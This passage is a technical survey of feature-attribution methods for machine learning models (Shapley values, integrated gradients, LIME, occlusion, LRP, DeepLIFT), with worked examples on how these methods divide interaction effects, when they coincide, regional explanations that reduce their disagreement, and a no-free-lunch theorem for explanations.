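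| Features in the interaction | Shapley value | LIME with equal weights | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1 |

LIME with equal weights nearly ignores large interactions, which an example with two features cannot reveal.

The general formula in the paper gives feature i a share of each dividend H(S). For integrated gradients, the formula holds only when applied to each term separately, because two terms over the same features can have different exponents. For example, the terms of x₁²·x₂ − x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) are 1 and −1, so the dividend is zero and the Shapley value is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives (⅔ − ⅓, ⅓ − ⅔) = (⅓, −⅓), which the formula cannot produce because any share of a zero dividend is zero.

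### The fourteen methods

Several of the fourteen methods are variants of others. Occlusion-patch removes a patch of an image and assigns the full drop in the model's output to every pixel in the patch. Prediction Difference averages Occlusion-1 over many baselines, and expected gradients does the same with integrated gradients. Deep SHAP passes scores back through a network by computing Shapley values at each layer. LRP-αβ separates the units that push a score up from those that push it down and weights the two groups by α and β. Deep Taylor is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0. The RevealCancel version of DeepLIFT also separates the two groups, but it averages over the two orders in which they can be added.

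| Method | Effects of feature i alone | Interactions that involve i | Scope of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | First-order term | None | Whole model, expanded at x |
| Epsilon-LRP | First-order term | None | ReLU network, expanded at x |
| Grad-CAM | First-order term | None | A linear model of the last feature maps |
| Occlusion-1 | All | All | Whole model |
| Occlusion-patch | All, plus those of other pixels in the patch | All, plus those of other pixels in the patch | Whole model |
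| Prediction Difference | As Occlusion-1, averaged | As Occlusion-1, averaged | Whole model |
| Integrated gradients | All | κᵢ / total degree | Whole model |
| Expected gradients | As integrated gradients, averaged | As integrated gradients, averaged | Whole model |
| Shapley value | All | 1/\|S\| | Whole model |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | All | κᵢ / total degree | One layer |
| Deep SHAP | All | 1/\|S\| | One layer |
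| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | All | By degree within i's group, halved if the interaction spans both groups | One layer |
| LRP-αβ | α or β times the effect | α or β times a share by degree, plus part of the interactions inside the other group | One layer |
| Deep Taylor | As LRP-αβ | As LRP-αβ | One layer |

### Where the weights hold

The first three rows do not belong with the others. Deng and colleagues derive the theorems for these rows from an expansion around the input, which they use to estimate the output at the baseline. The theorems for the other eleven methods expand around the baseline. In the running example, the first-order terms at the baseline are (0, 2), but gradient times input returns (24, 14). The paper uses the same symbol for both kinds of first-order term, but they are different quantities, so gradient times input does not assign weights to the effects that the Shapley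 value divides.

Gradient times input can be described in the same terms as the other methods. Differentiating a term of degree κᵢ in xᵢ with respect to xᵢ, then multiplying by xᵢ, gives κᵢ times that term. With a zero baseline, gradient times input therefore gives each feature κᵢ times every effect it takes part in, which is why it counts the 12 twice for x₁ in the running example. On this reading, the method includes interactions but counts them too often, and integrated gradients corrects this by dividing each term by its total degree.

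The last five rows hold only within one layer, where the "features" are the units of the layer below. For DeepLIFT, the theorem restates its equality with integrated gradients for a single activation function. The weights do not generally hold across a deeper network. For example, a network can compute (x₁² + x₂)² by first squaring x₁ and then squaring the sum. In the expansion x₁⁴ + 2·x₁²·x₂ + x₂², the interaction term equals 2 at (1, 1) and has degrees (2, 1), so integrated gradients gives (7/3, 5/3). DeepLIFT gives (2, 2), because the two hidden units have equal degree at the outer layer. Deep SHAP has the same problem. If a network computes x₁·x₂·x₃ as (x₁·x₂)·x₃, Deep SHAP assigns half of the product to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others, while the Shapley values of the whole function assign a third to each.

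ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, and a series taken elsewhere can miss how the function changes beyond a kink. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is flat around a zero baseline, so all its Taylor terms there are zero, although the output at (2, 1) is 2. The Harsanyi dividends still exist because they are computed from outputs alone. They are 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair, which gives Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients gives (4/3, 2/3), which amounts to assigning 1/3 of the interaction to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. The Taylor series has no nonzero terms whose degrees could explain that split.

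Deng and colleagues suggest studying ReLU networks through softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supports part of this idea by showing that integrated gradients gives the same attributions for a ReLU network as for softplus approximations of it. This result can apply only where integrated gradients is defined. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients is undefined because the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere along the path, while the Shapley value is (½, ½).

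Replacing ReLU with softplus may still not give usable Taylor terms, because the series around the baseline may diverge at the input. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the series for the ordinary softplus just converges at (2, 1), but the series for a version twice as sharp does not. The closer the approximation is to ReLU, the smaller the region around the baseline where the series converges.

The same problem can arise in sigmoid networks. In the earlier classifier with logit −4 + 6·x₁ + 3·x₂, the logit rises by 9 between the baseline and the input (1, 1), but the series for the probability converges only for changes smaller than about 5.1. The interaction is −0.138. The Shapley value gives half of it to each feature, whereas integrated gradients gives −0.213 (154%) to x₁ and +0.074 (−54%) to x₂. No single pair of degrees could produce those percentages.

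### The fitting errors

Deng and colleagues checked their formulas on models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For seven methods, they compared the actual attributions with those rebuilt from Taylor terms and measured the difference as a percentage of the attribution's length.

| Method | Second-order polynomial | Small sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
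| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion of 2×2 patches | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The errors are small, but the test was easy. The team used only first- and second-order Taylor terms because there are far too many to compute them all. A second-order polynomial has no higher-order terms, so its errors of 0.12% and 0.16% come from numerical integration. For the three-layer network, the team created each baseline by adding random noise to the input, and almost any smooth function is close to its second-order expansion between two nearby points. An all-black baseline is much further from most images.

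The test also can't distinguish the Shapley weights from those of integrated gradients. Every second-order interaction has the form xᵢ·xⱼ, where both features have degree 1, so both methods assign half to each feature. The two methods first differ at third order, on terms such as x₁²·x₂. The zero for gradient times input is uninformative too, because its "reformulation" is the method's own formula. The test did not include any of the methods that pass scores back through the layers.

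### Three principles of fair allocation

From the common form, Deng and colleagues derive three principles for a faithful attribution:

- Low approximation error: the attributions cover almost all the Taylor terms.
- No unrelated allocation: an independent effect goes only to its own feature, and an interaction only to its members.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect add up to the whole effect.

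They report that gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and Grad-CAM fail the first principle because they use only first-order terms. LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor and Occlusion-patch fail the second. Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch and Prediction Difference fail the third because they credit each feature in an interaction with the interaction's whole effect. The Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients, Deep SHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT satisfy all three.

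Some of these verdicts depend on the choices above. If we expand gradient times input at the baseline, it fails the complete allocation requirement instead of the low approximation error requirement. The passing verdicts for DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP apply to single layers.

More importantly, the principles leave the division itself open. In the running example, every attribution of the form

(12w, 2 + 12·(1 − w))

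with w between 0 and 1 satisfies all three. The Shapley value has w = ½ and integrated gradients has w = ⅔. Even w = 0 passes, which gives (0, 14) and treats x₁ as irrelevant. The principles can therefore rule out (12, 14), but they can't settle the disagreement between (8, 6) and (6, 8). Deng and colleagues say themselves that a method which satisfies the principles is not necessarily ideal.

The list of principles has also changed. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) asked for low approximation error, correct assignment of contributions and an unbiased choice of baseline. The later list splits the second requirement in two and drops the one about baselines, although the baseline determines how much of a prediction counts as interaction.

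To show that the principles matter, the 2023 paper compares them with two existing tests. The first, infidelity, measures how badly attributions predict the change in output when someone perturbs the input. On two small sigmoid networks, methods that pass all three principles usually did better. This partly follows from how infidelity is defined, since a method that counts interactions several times will often overestimate the effect of removing many pixels together. The second test checks whether the top-ranked pixels lie inside a box people drew around the object. On two larger image classifiers, methods that pass all three principles did slightly better on average. But a network can rely on the background, so agreement with the box does not show that an attribution is faithful.

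### Axioms as rules for dividing synergies

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, approach the same problem from axioms. They treat the dividend H(S) as a function of the input x and call it a synergy function. It depends only on the features in S and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Every model, with or without a Taylor series, can be written as a sum of synergy functions in exactly one way.

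They also prove that this is the only full account of interactions with four properties:

- The interactions of all sets add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- A set that contains an unused feature has no interaction.
- If the output stays constant while only the features in S vary from the baseline, S has no interaction.
- Adding a function in which S has no interaction leaves the interaction of S unchanged.

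The proof works upwards from single features, as in Deng and colleagues' Theorem 1. It relies heavily on the third property, which some methods violate. One is Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), it reports an interaction of only ½ and assigns each feature a main effect of ¼, although neither feature has any effect alone. The property also assumes that a feature at its baseline is absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline with that meaning, and that explanations of this type may be unsuitable for them.

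Familiar axioms constrain how a method divides synergies among features. Linearity lets the method divide each synergy separately and add the results. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the whole synergy, and zero credit for unused features means that only the features in a synergy receive a share of it. The second and third principles of Deng and colleagues are essentially these last two axioms, applied to one effect at a time.

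The remaining choice is how to divide each synergy among its features, and the paper gives a uniqueness result for each of the two methods. The Shapley value is the only linear method that divides every synergy equally. Integrated gradients is the only linear method that divides each monomial in proportion to its features' exponents and whose attributions for a model's Taylor polynomials converge to those for the model itself. The second result assumes that the Taylor series of an analytic model converges over the whole range of inputs, which is true of polynomials but not of every sigmoid network. Neither result is a reason to prefer its method, because each includes the dividing rule among its assumptions.

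Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a reason to prefer the split by degree. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature, which they find "intuitively incorrect" because x₁ supplies a hundred factors of 2 and x₂ only one. Integrated gradients, which splits by degree, gives x₁ 100/101 of the output.

The split that integrated gradients produces depends on how the features are encoded. Suppose a model values a square plot of land at side² × price per square metre. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns two thirds of the value to the side length and one third to the price. If the input is the area instead of the side length, the model becomes area × price and the split is half and half, even though the plot and the prediction are the same. The Shapley value gives each feature half in both cases, because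 it depends only on which features are present.

Deng and colleagues, however, suggest that equal division may suit image classification better, because integrated gradients tends to favour pixels with large values, such as white ones. A pixel's value affects which Taylor terms are large, but not the fraction of each term that the pixel receives. For x₁²·x₂ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 1), the terms are 4 and 2. Integrated gradients gives 10/3 to x₁ and 8/3 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives 3 to each.

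### What makes integrated gradients unique

The paper that introduced integrated gradients made a stronger claim that the method is unique. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) recounts the argument that only path methods satisfy a certain list of axioms, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. A path method integrates the gradient along a path from the baseline to x, and integrated gradients uses the straight line. The original paper acknowledged that the Shapley value meets the same conditions, but objected to the amount of computation it requires. Later work found counterexamples to both steps of the argument. One reason the proof failed is that it borrowed cost-sharing theorems that do not transfer directly to machine learning models.

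*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* (journal version 2025) repairs the argument. It starts from the 2022 paper's theorem that, for analytic models, a method satisfies four axioms exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths never move a feature away from its final value. The axioms are completeness, linearity, zero credit for unused features, and non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the features move towards x.

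The Shapley value and integrated gradients both belong to this family. The Shapley value averages over d! paths, one for each order in which the features can switch from baseline to input. In the running example, the two paths give (0, 14) and (12, 2), which average to (6, 8). Integrated gradients uses only the diagonal path from baseline to input.

Two further conditions single out integrated gradients among methods that use a single path of this kind. Symmetric features with equal values and baselines must receive equal credit, and changing a feature's units or zero point must not change the attributions. But the restriction to a single path already excludes the Shapley value. Another characterisation covers all baseline methods and relies on proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The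 Shapley value violates this condition. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), the output is 27, and integrated gradients gives (9, 18) while the Shapley value gives (10, 17).

Other axioms favour the Shapley value. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's conditions for characterising the baseline Shapley value is that if the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this condition. An example is min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and x₂ = 2. When x₁ = 1, x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline, so it gets the entire output of 1. When x₁ = 3, x₂ is the smaller input all along the path, so x₁ gets 0, even though the output has risen to 2. The Shapley value of x₁ instead rises from 0.5 to 1.

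Proportionality rules out (6, 8), and the monotonicity condition rules out (8, 6). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different combinations of axioms each lead to their own unique method. They recommend choosing a method based on the context of the application.

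## Models and data for which the methods must agree

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value return identical attributions for some models, and for the simplest models nearly all the methods that measure contribution return those same attributions. The results below start with the strictest condition on the model and gradually relax it. They assume that every method explains the same output and compares it with the same fixed baseline x′. LIME here means the version with a constant term and no penalty, which removes a feature by setting it to its baseline value.

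### Linear models

For f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, the contribution methods give

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

which is the weight times the distance from the baseline. Moving feature i from its baseline to its actual value changes the output by this amount, whatever values the other features have. Occlusion-1 measures one such change and the Shapley value averages several, so both return it. The derivative is wᵢ everywhere, so integrated gradients returns it too, and so does gradient times input if we multiply by x − x′ instead of x. LIME's regression can match the outputs for all masks exactly, which forces its coefficients to equal these changes.

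For a linear model, marginal removal is equivalent to using a single baseline at the mean, even if the features are correlated. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues prove this as part of a more general theorem in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024).

A few methods disagree with the others even in these cases. They include conditional Shapley values, the tabular version of LIME, and RISE, which gives (1.5, 1.5) for x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline.

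Gradient times input can disagree with the other methods when the model is nonlinear in even one feature. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives 2, while the other methods give 1.

### Additive models

An additive model is a sum of functions of single features:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

Statisticians call it a generalized additive model, or GAM. Each gᵢ can be as curved as we like, but no feature changes the effect of another. Occlusion-1, the baseline Shapley value, integrated gradients and LIME all give

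φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

The argument for Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value is the same as before. For integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is the slope of gᵢ, and integrating it from x′ᵢ to xᵢ gives the difference. For LIME, the output under a mask z is

f(x′) + the sum of zᵢ · (gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ))

This is linear in the mask, so the fit is exact and the kernel width no longer matters.

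LIME needs a constant term to represent f(x′). For example, the model 1 + x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline outputs 1, 2, 2 and 3 on the four masks. With equal weights and no constant term, the regression gives each feature 5/3 instead of 1. For integrated gradients, each gᵢ must have no jumps.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove the corresponding result for marginal Shapley values, which recover each curve gᵢ up to a constant even if the features are dependent. They also trained a GAM on a travel dataset and applied the standard KernelSHAP software to the model. For the feature they plotted, the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on its stepped curve.

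Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that Shapley values do not depend on the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of x and perform no local function approximation. Han and colleagues, however, list KernelSHAP as an instance of local function approximation. The claims differ because Bordt and von Luxburg use "neighbourhood" to mean the inputs close to x, while Han and colleagues use it to mean the set of masked inputs, many of which are far from x.

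The model has to be additive at the masked inputs as well as on real data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real input, so that f = x₁·x₂ matches the additive model x₁² on all the data. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, removing one feature creates the input (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the two models differ at (1, 0). For the product, Occlusion-1 gives the attributions (1, 1) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½).

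### Multilinear models

A model is multilinear if no term raises a feature to a power above one, as in x₁ + 3·x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₂·x₃. For such a model, integrated gradients equals the baseline Shapley value for every baseline. The proof starts by rewriting each xᵢ as x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's baseline value. Multiplying out gives a sum of products of differences from the baseline, in which each difference has degree one. Integrated gradients divides each product among its features in proportion to their degrees, so each feature in a product of k differences gets 1/k of it, which is also its Shapley share.

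Occlusion-1 no longer agrees with integrated gradients or the Shapley value. Squaring a feature inside a product, as in the running example x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂, makes those two methods disagree with each other as well.

Additive models need not be multilinear. For example, x₁² is additive but not multilinear. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both linear in the model, so they also agree on the sum of an additive model and a multilinear one, such as x₁² + x₁·x₂.

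The Shapley value and equally weighted LIME agree when no interaction involves more than two features, because both methods split a pair's joint effect equally between the two features. This holds however curved the functions are, which is why both methods gave (6, 8) in the running example.

If the features are independent, the theorem of Fumagalli and colleagues extends from linear to multilinear models, because the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages. The extension can fail when features are correlated. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, the Shapley attribution for the model x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5) with the baseline at the mean, but (0.1, 0.1) with marginal removal. The attributions differ because the model's average output is 0.8, while its output at the mean is 0.

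### Inputs that differ little from the baseline

Some agreement depends on the input and holds for almost any model. Occlusion-1, the Shapley value and LIME all attribute the whole change in output to one feature, and zero to the others, if only that feature differs from its baseline value. Integrated gradients does the same if the output has no jumps along the path from the baseline to the input.

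The methods also agree more closely as the input approaches the baseline. For a smooth model, halving every feature's distance from the baseline roughly halves the effects of single features but divides the joint effect of a pair by at least about four. In the running example, moving the input from (1, 2) to (0.1, 0.2) shrinks the interaction from 12 to 0.012, while x₂'s own effect falls only from 2 to 0.2. Integrated gradients then gives (0.008, 0.204) and the Shapley value gives (0.006, 0.206), so they now rank the features in the same order.

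| Condition | Methods that coincide | Example just outside the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Gradient times distance from baseline, integrated gradients, baseline Shapley value, Occlusion-1, LIME | x₁² |
| Additive model without jumps | Integrated gradients, baseline Shapley value, Occlusion-1, LIME | x₁·x₂ |
| Multilinear model | Integrated gradients, baseline Shapley value | x₁²·x₂ |
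| Interactions between pairs only | Baseline Shapley value, LIME with equal weights | x₁·x₂·x₃ |
| ReLU network without biases, zero baseline | Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| Only one feature differs from the baseline, no jumps | Integrated gradients, baseline Shapley value, Occlusion-1, LIME | Two features differ |

### Functional decomposition as a common language

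Most of these results come from splitting a model into the effects of single features and the joint effects of groups. Functional decomposition does this for any removal operation. It writes the model as a sum with one component for each set of features:

f(x) = f_∅ + the sum of fᵢ(xᵢ) + the sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f_∅ is the output with every feature removed. The value of every other component at x is the Harsanyi dividend of its set of features under the chosen removal operation. If the features are independent and removal averages over the data, the components are uncorrelated and their variances sum to the variance of the output. This case is called functional ANOVA, after analysis of variance in statistics.

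Fumagalli and colleagues use the decomposition to separate two choices. The removal operation (baseline, marginal or conditional) fixes the components. The method then fixes how much of each component a feature receives:

- The pure effect of feature i is fᵢ alone.
- The partial effect adds an equal share of every interaction that involves i, which gives the Shapley value.
- The full effect adds the whole of each such interaction, as Occlusion-1 does.

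They illustrate this with the model 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃ and a fourth feature that is noise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁ has a pure effect of 2, a partial effect of 2.83 and a full effect of 4. When the features were independent, all three removal operations gave matching results. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the conditional pure effects were equally high for all four features, including the noise, and the conditional full effects were small, because each feature alone predicts most of what the others would contribute but adds little once they are known.

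Conditional removal can therefore create an interaction that is absent from the model's formula. In the earlier example of f = x₁ with correlation 0.8, it adds an interaction of 1 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.8 between x₁ and x₂. This is why the pure, partial and full effects differed there, even though the model is linear and uses only one feature. For the same reason, Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that conditional Shapley values recover a GAM requires independent features.

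They also prove that value functions and decompositions correspond one to one, provided v(S) depends only on the features in S. Writing a model as a sum of components therefore implies a choice of removal operation, and vice versa. For example, we can treat x₁·x₂ as a single interaction or split it into an effect x₁ and an interaction x₁·x₂ − x₁. The first version corresponds to a baseline of (0, 0) and gives Shapley values of (3, 3) at the input (2, 3), while the second corresponds to a baseline of (0, 1) and gives (4, 2).

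Methods that score groups of features as well as single ones must also agree on some models. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. If no interaction in the model involves more than n features, these values equal the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices, and all three return the model's components. The proof requires marginal removal or independent features.

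*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) extends the link beyond Shapley values. It shows that every valid additive decomposition comes from some way of removing features. Under mild conditions, three choices then determine any removal-based attribution: the model behaviour, the decomposition, and a set of constants that weight the outputs v(S). Covert and colleagues had proposed similar choices, but this paper's stricter definitions make it possible to prove a method's properties from its decomposition.

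The result also covers methods that were not designed with game theory in mind. RISE, for instance, gives x₁ its own effect, half of x₂'s own effect, and half of the interaction between them. In the running example this is 0 + ½ · 2 + ½ · 12 = 7. Because RISE includes half of x₂'s own effect, it differs from the other methods even on linear models.

The language cannot fully describe methods that need more detail than a component provides. Integrated gradients, for example, divides an interaction according to its exponents. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not fully cover LIME or some gradient methods.

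### Reducing disagreement by region

If interactions cause disagreement, removing them should restore agreement. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* by dividing the data into regions where a model is closer to additive. They compared three methods that all use marginal removal. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show a feature's pure effect, SHAP gives its partial effect, and a version of permutation importance (PFI) gives its full effect.

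Their toy model outputs x₀ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise. All features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At x₀ = 1, x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the output is 1. The attributions at this input are as follows.

| Feature | PDP | SHAP | PFI | All three, using only data with x₁ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

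With the whole dataset as background, the methods disagree about every feature. SHAP gives −0.25 to x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the output near this input. *Regional Explanations* argues more generally that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent.

Within the region where x₁ ≥ 0, the model is x₀ and the methods no longer disagree. However, every method now gives x₁ zero attribution, even though x₁ decides which feature the model uses. Only the definition of the region shows that role, so a reader needs both the definition and the attributions.

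Laberge and colleagues find regions automatically by growing a decision tree. At each step, the algorithm tries splitting the data at different thresholds of the features that interact most. For each candidate split, it measures how far the model is from additive on each side, using only that side's data as background. It keeps the split with the lowest total distance across the two sides, then repeats the process on each side. The distance can be the squared error of the model's additive components, the squared gap between PDP and PFI, or a measure from an earlier regional method called GADGET.

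The experiments used six datasets, including Adult Income, bike rentals and California housing prices. On each dataset, the team trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees with five random seeds each, making 60 models. They then grew nine trees per model, one for each combination of the three measures and depths of one to three, for a total of 540. Each tree used a sample of 600 data points.

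Disagreement could fall just because the attributions have become smaller. In a small region the background data resemble the input, so there is less to explain, and even trees with random splits reduced disagreement. The team therefore compared their trees, which targeted interactions, with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output, which directly minimise the size of the attributions. The regression trees produced the smallest attributions, but the trees that targeted interactions reduced disagreement significantly more than both controls in paired t-tests. The choice of measure mattered less, making a significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons, and the PDP-PFI gap did best in all 7.

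The bike data contain such an interaction. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the feature "working day" mainly changes the effect of the hour. For a random forest, PFI ranked "working day" second among the features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and PDP gave it no importance. Every tree grown on these data split on it first.

*GRANITE*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives percentages for the same data and extends the approach to disagreement over removal. It learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. The results below are for gradient-boosted trees, relative to the disagreement without regions.

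| Disagreement between | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Full and pure effects on loss | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional and marginal removal, pure effects on predictions | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal removal, full effects on loss | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar figures. The first two rows compare methods with the same removal operation, and *GRANITE* proves that any gap between such methods is a weighted sum of interactions. The experiments show that a few readable regions, at most eight at depth 3, can remove most of the gap.

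But falls of this size do not prove that a model has natural additive regions. The model x₁·x₂, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1, has no additive region, yet halving the regions once, twice and three times, alternating between the two features, leaves 25%, 6% and 2% of the squared disagreement between full and pure effects. The controls of Laberge and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages. *GRANITE* notes that smoothly varying effects may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

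Agreement at a single input is also weak evidence that a model has no interactions, because interactions can cancel. The model (x₁ − x₃)·(x₂ − x₄) consists entirely of interactions, but at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, every contribution method in the first row of the coincidence table gives zero to all four features. If the features are independent, interactions can't cancel across the whole dataset, because the average squared gap between two of these methods, summed over features, is a weighted sum of the interactions' variances. For an interaction among k features, the weight is k between PDP and PFI, 1/k between PDP and SHAP, and (k − 1)²/k between SHAP and PFI. SHAP is therefore equally far from PDP and PFI for pairwise interactions, but much closer to PDP for an interaction among ten features, where the weights are 0.1 and 8.1.

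Merging interacting features into groups also reduces disagreement. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad) proves that once features are grouped, only interactions between groups cause disagreement. In the running example, Occlusion-1, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all assign the whole 14 to a group containing both features, but the explanation no longer separates x₁ from x₂.

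### How close trained models come

Bordt and von Luxburg measured how much interaction there is in a GAM, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Their score is the average number of features in a component, with each component weighted by its absolute size, so an additive model scores 1. They used four datasets, which were German Credit, Iris, and two survey datasets on income and travel.

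The GAM was fairly competitive in accuracy, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The amount of interaction varied widely and did not correspond to accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high interaction score but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. So on tabular data like these, an additive model may lose little accuracy, but one should not expect a random forest or nearest-neighbour classifier to be close to additive.

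A simple model can have a high score. One example is a rule that outputs 1 if any of ten binary features is 1. When all ten are 1 and the baseline is zero, each of the 1,023 groups of features has a component of +1 or −1, and the average group has about five members. The score is also hard to estimate, because it requires the outputs for all subsets of features and small errors accumulate. In a test on an artificial function, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect the presence of a seven-way interaction.

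Some neural networks are close to linear. Attribution methods agreed almost completely on Garreau and Mardaoui's one-hidden-layer image network and on the shallow film-review network of Ancona and colleagues. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) reward a network during training when different explainers agree. According to Laberge and colleagues, this tends to make the network more linear. Because this agreement comes from changing the model, it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

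Interactions are likely in language models because words change each other's meaning. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a sentiment model's score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, so the methods disagreed even on its sign. The sign changed because "but" had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

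## The no-free-lunch theorem and what it says about choosing a method

When a model has interactions, the methods usually give different attributions, so a user has to choose among them. Han and colleagues argue that no explanation can be best in every neighbourhood. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after older theorems about learning and optimisation, and propose a rule for choosing a method.

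### The theorem and its proof

In local function approximation, the explanation g* is the simple model that best fits f over a neighbourhood of the input x. Theorem 3 compares its fit with a measure of how far f is from the whole class G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over all inputs t of ℓ(f, g, 0, t)]

Here ℓ(f, g, 0, t) is the loss of g at the point t. Each simple model has some input where it fits f worst, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these worst losses.

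Suppose the loss of g* is at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁. According to the theorem, there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ where

max over ξ in Z₂ of ℓ(f, g*, x, ξ) ≥ d(f, G)

The proof has three steps:

1. Find the input t* at which g* has its largest loss.
2. Let Z₂ be the uniform distribution along the straight line from x to t*. This neighbourhood contains t*, so its largest loss is the loss at t*.
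3. The worst loss of g* cannot be smaller than d(f, G), because g* belongs to G and d(f, G) is the smallest worst loss of any model in G.

The proof never uses Z₁ or ε, so the conclusion holds for every model in G, whether or not it fits f well anywhere.

The proof needs two small corrections, although Han and colleagues say it makes no assumptions about the inputs. With binary features, the points between x and t* are not valid inputs, so Z₂ should contain only t*. Step 2 also assumes that the loss depends only on the altered input, but in the losses Han and colleagues use for LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, the simple model receives the noise rather than the altered input. For these methods, one can define d(f, G) around x and look for the worst noise value.

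### Fitting a line to a parabola

Suppose f(t) = t² on the interval from −1 to 1, G is the set of all straight lines, and the loss is the absolute error. The tangent to f at 0 is the line g = 0. Its error is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1 from 0, but reaches 1 at t = −1 and t = 1.

No line does well on the whole interval. Write e(t) for the error t² − a − bt of a line a + bt. Then

e(1) + e(−1) − 2e(0) = 2

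whatever a and b are. If all three errors were smaller than ½ in size, the left side would be smaller than 2, so every line errs by at least ½ somewhere. The horizontal line g = ½ achieves this minimum, so d(f, G) = ½. If G contains only lines through the origin, as in the table of eight methods, the minimum rises to 1 and the tangent achieves it.

### How strong the theorem is

The theorem is essentially that a simple model cannot fit a complicated one everywhere. It is correct, but several stronger claims do not follow from it.

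The bad neighbourhood may be irrelevant to the user because the proof allows any possible input. For a loan model, the worst input could be an applicant with a negative income. If we allow only realistic inputs, the theorem still holds, but d(f, G) can become very small. For the parabola on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, it is only 0.005.

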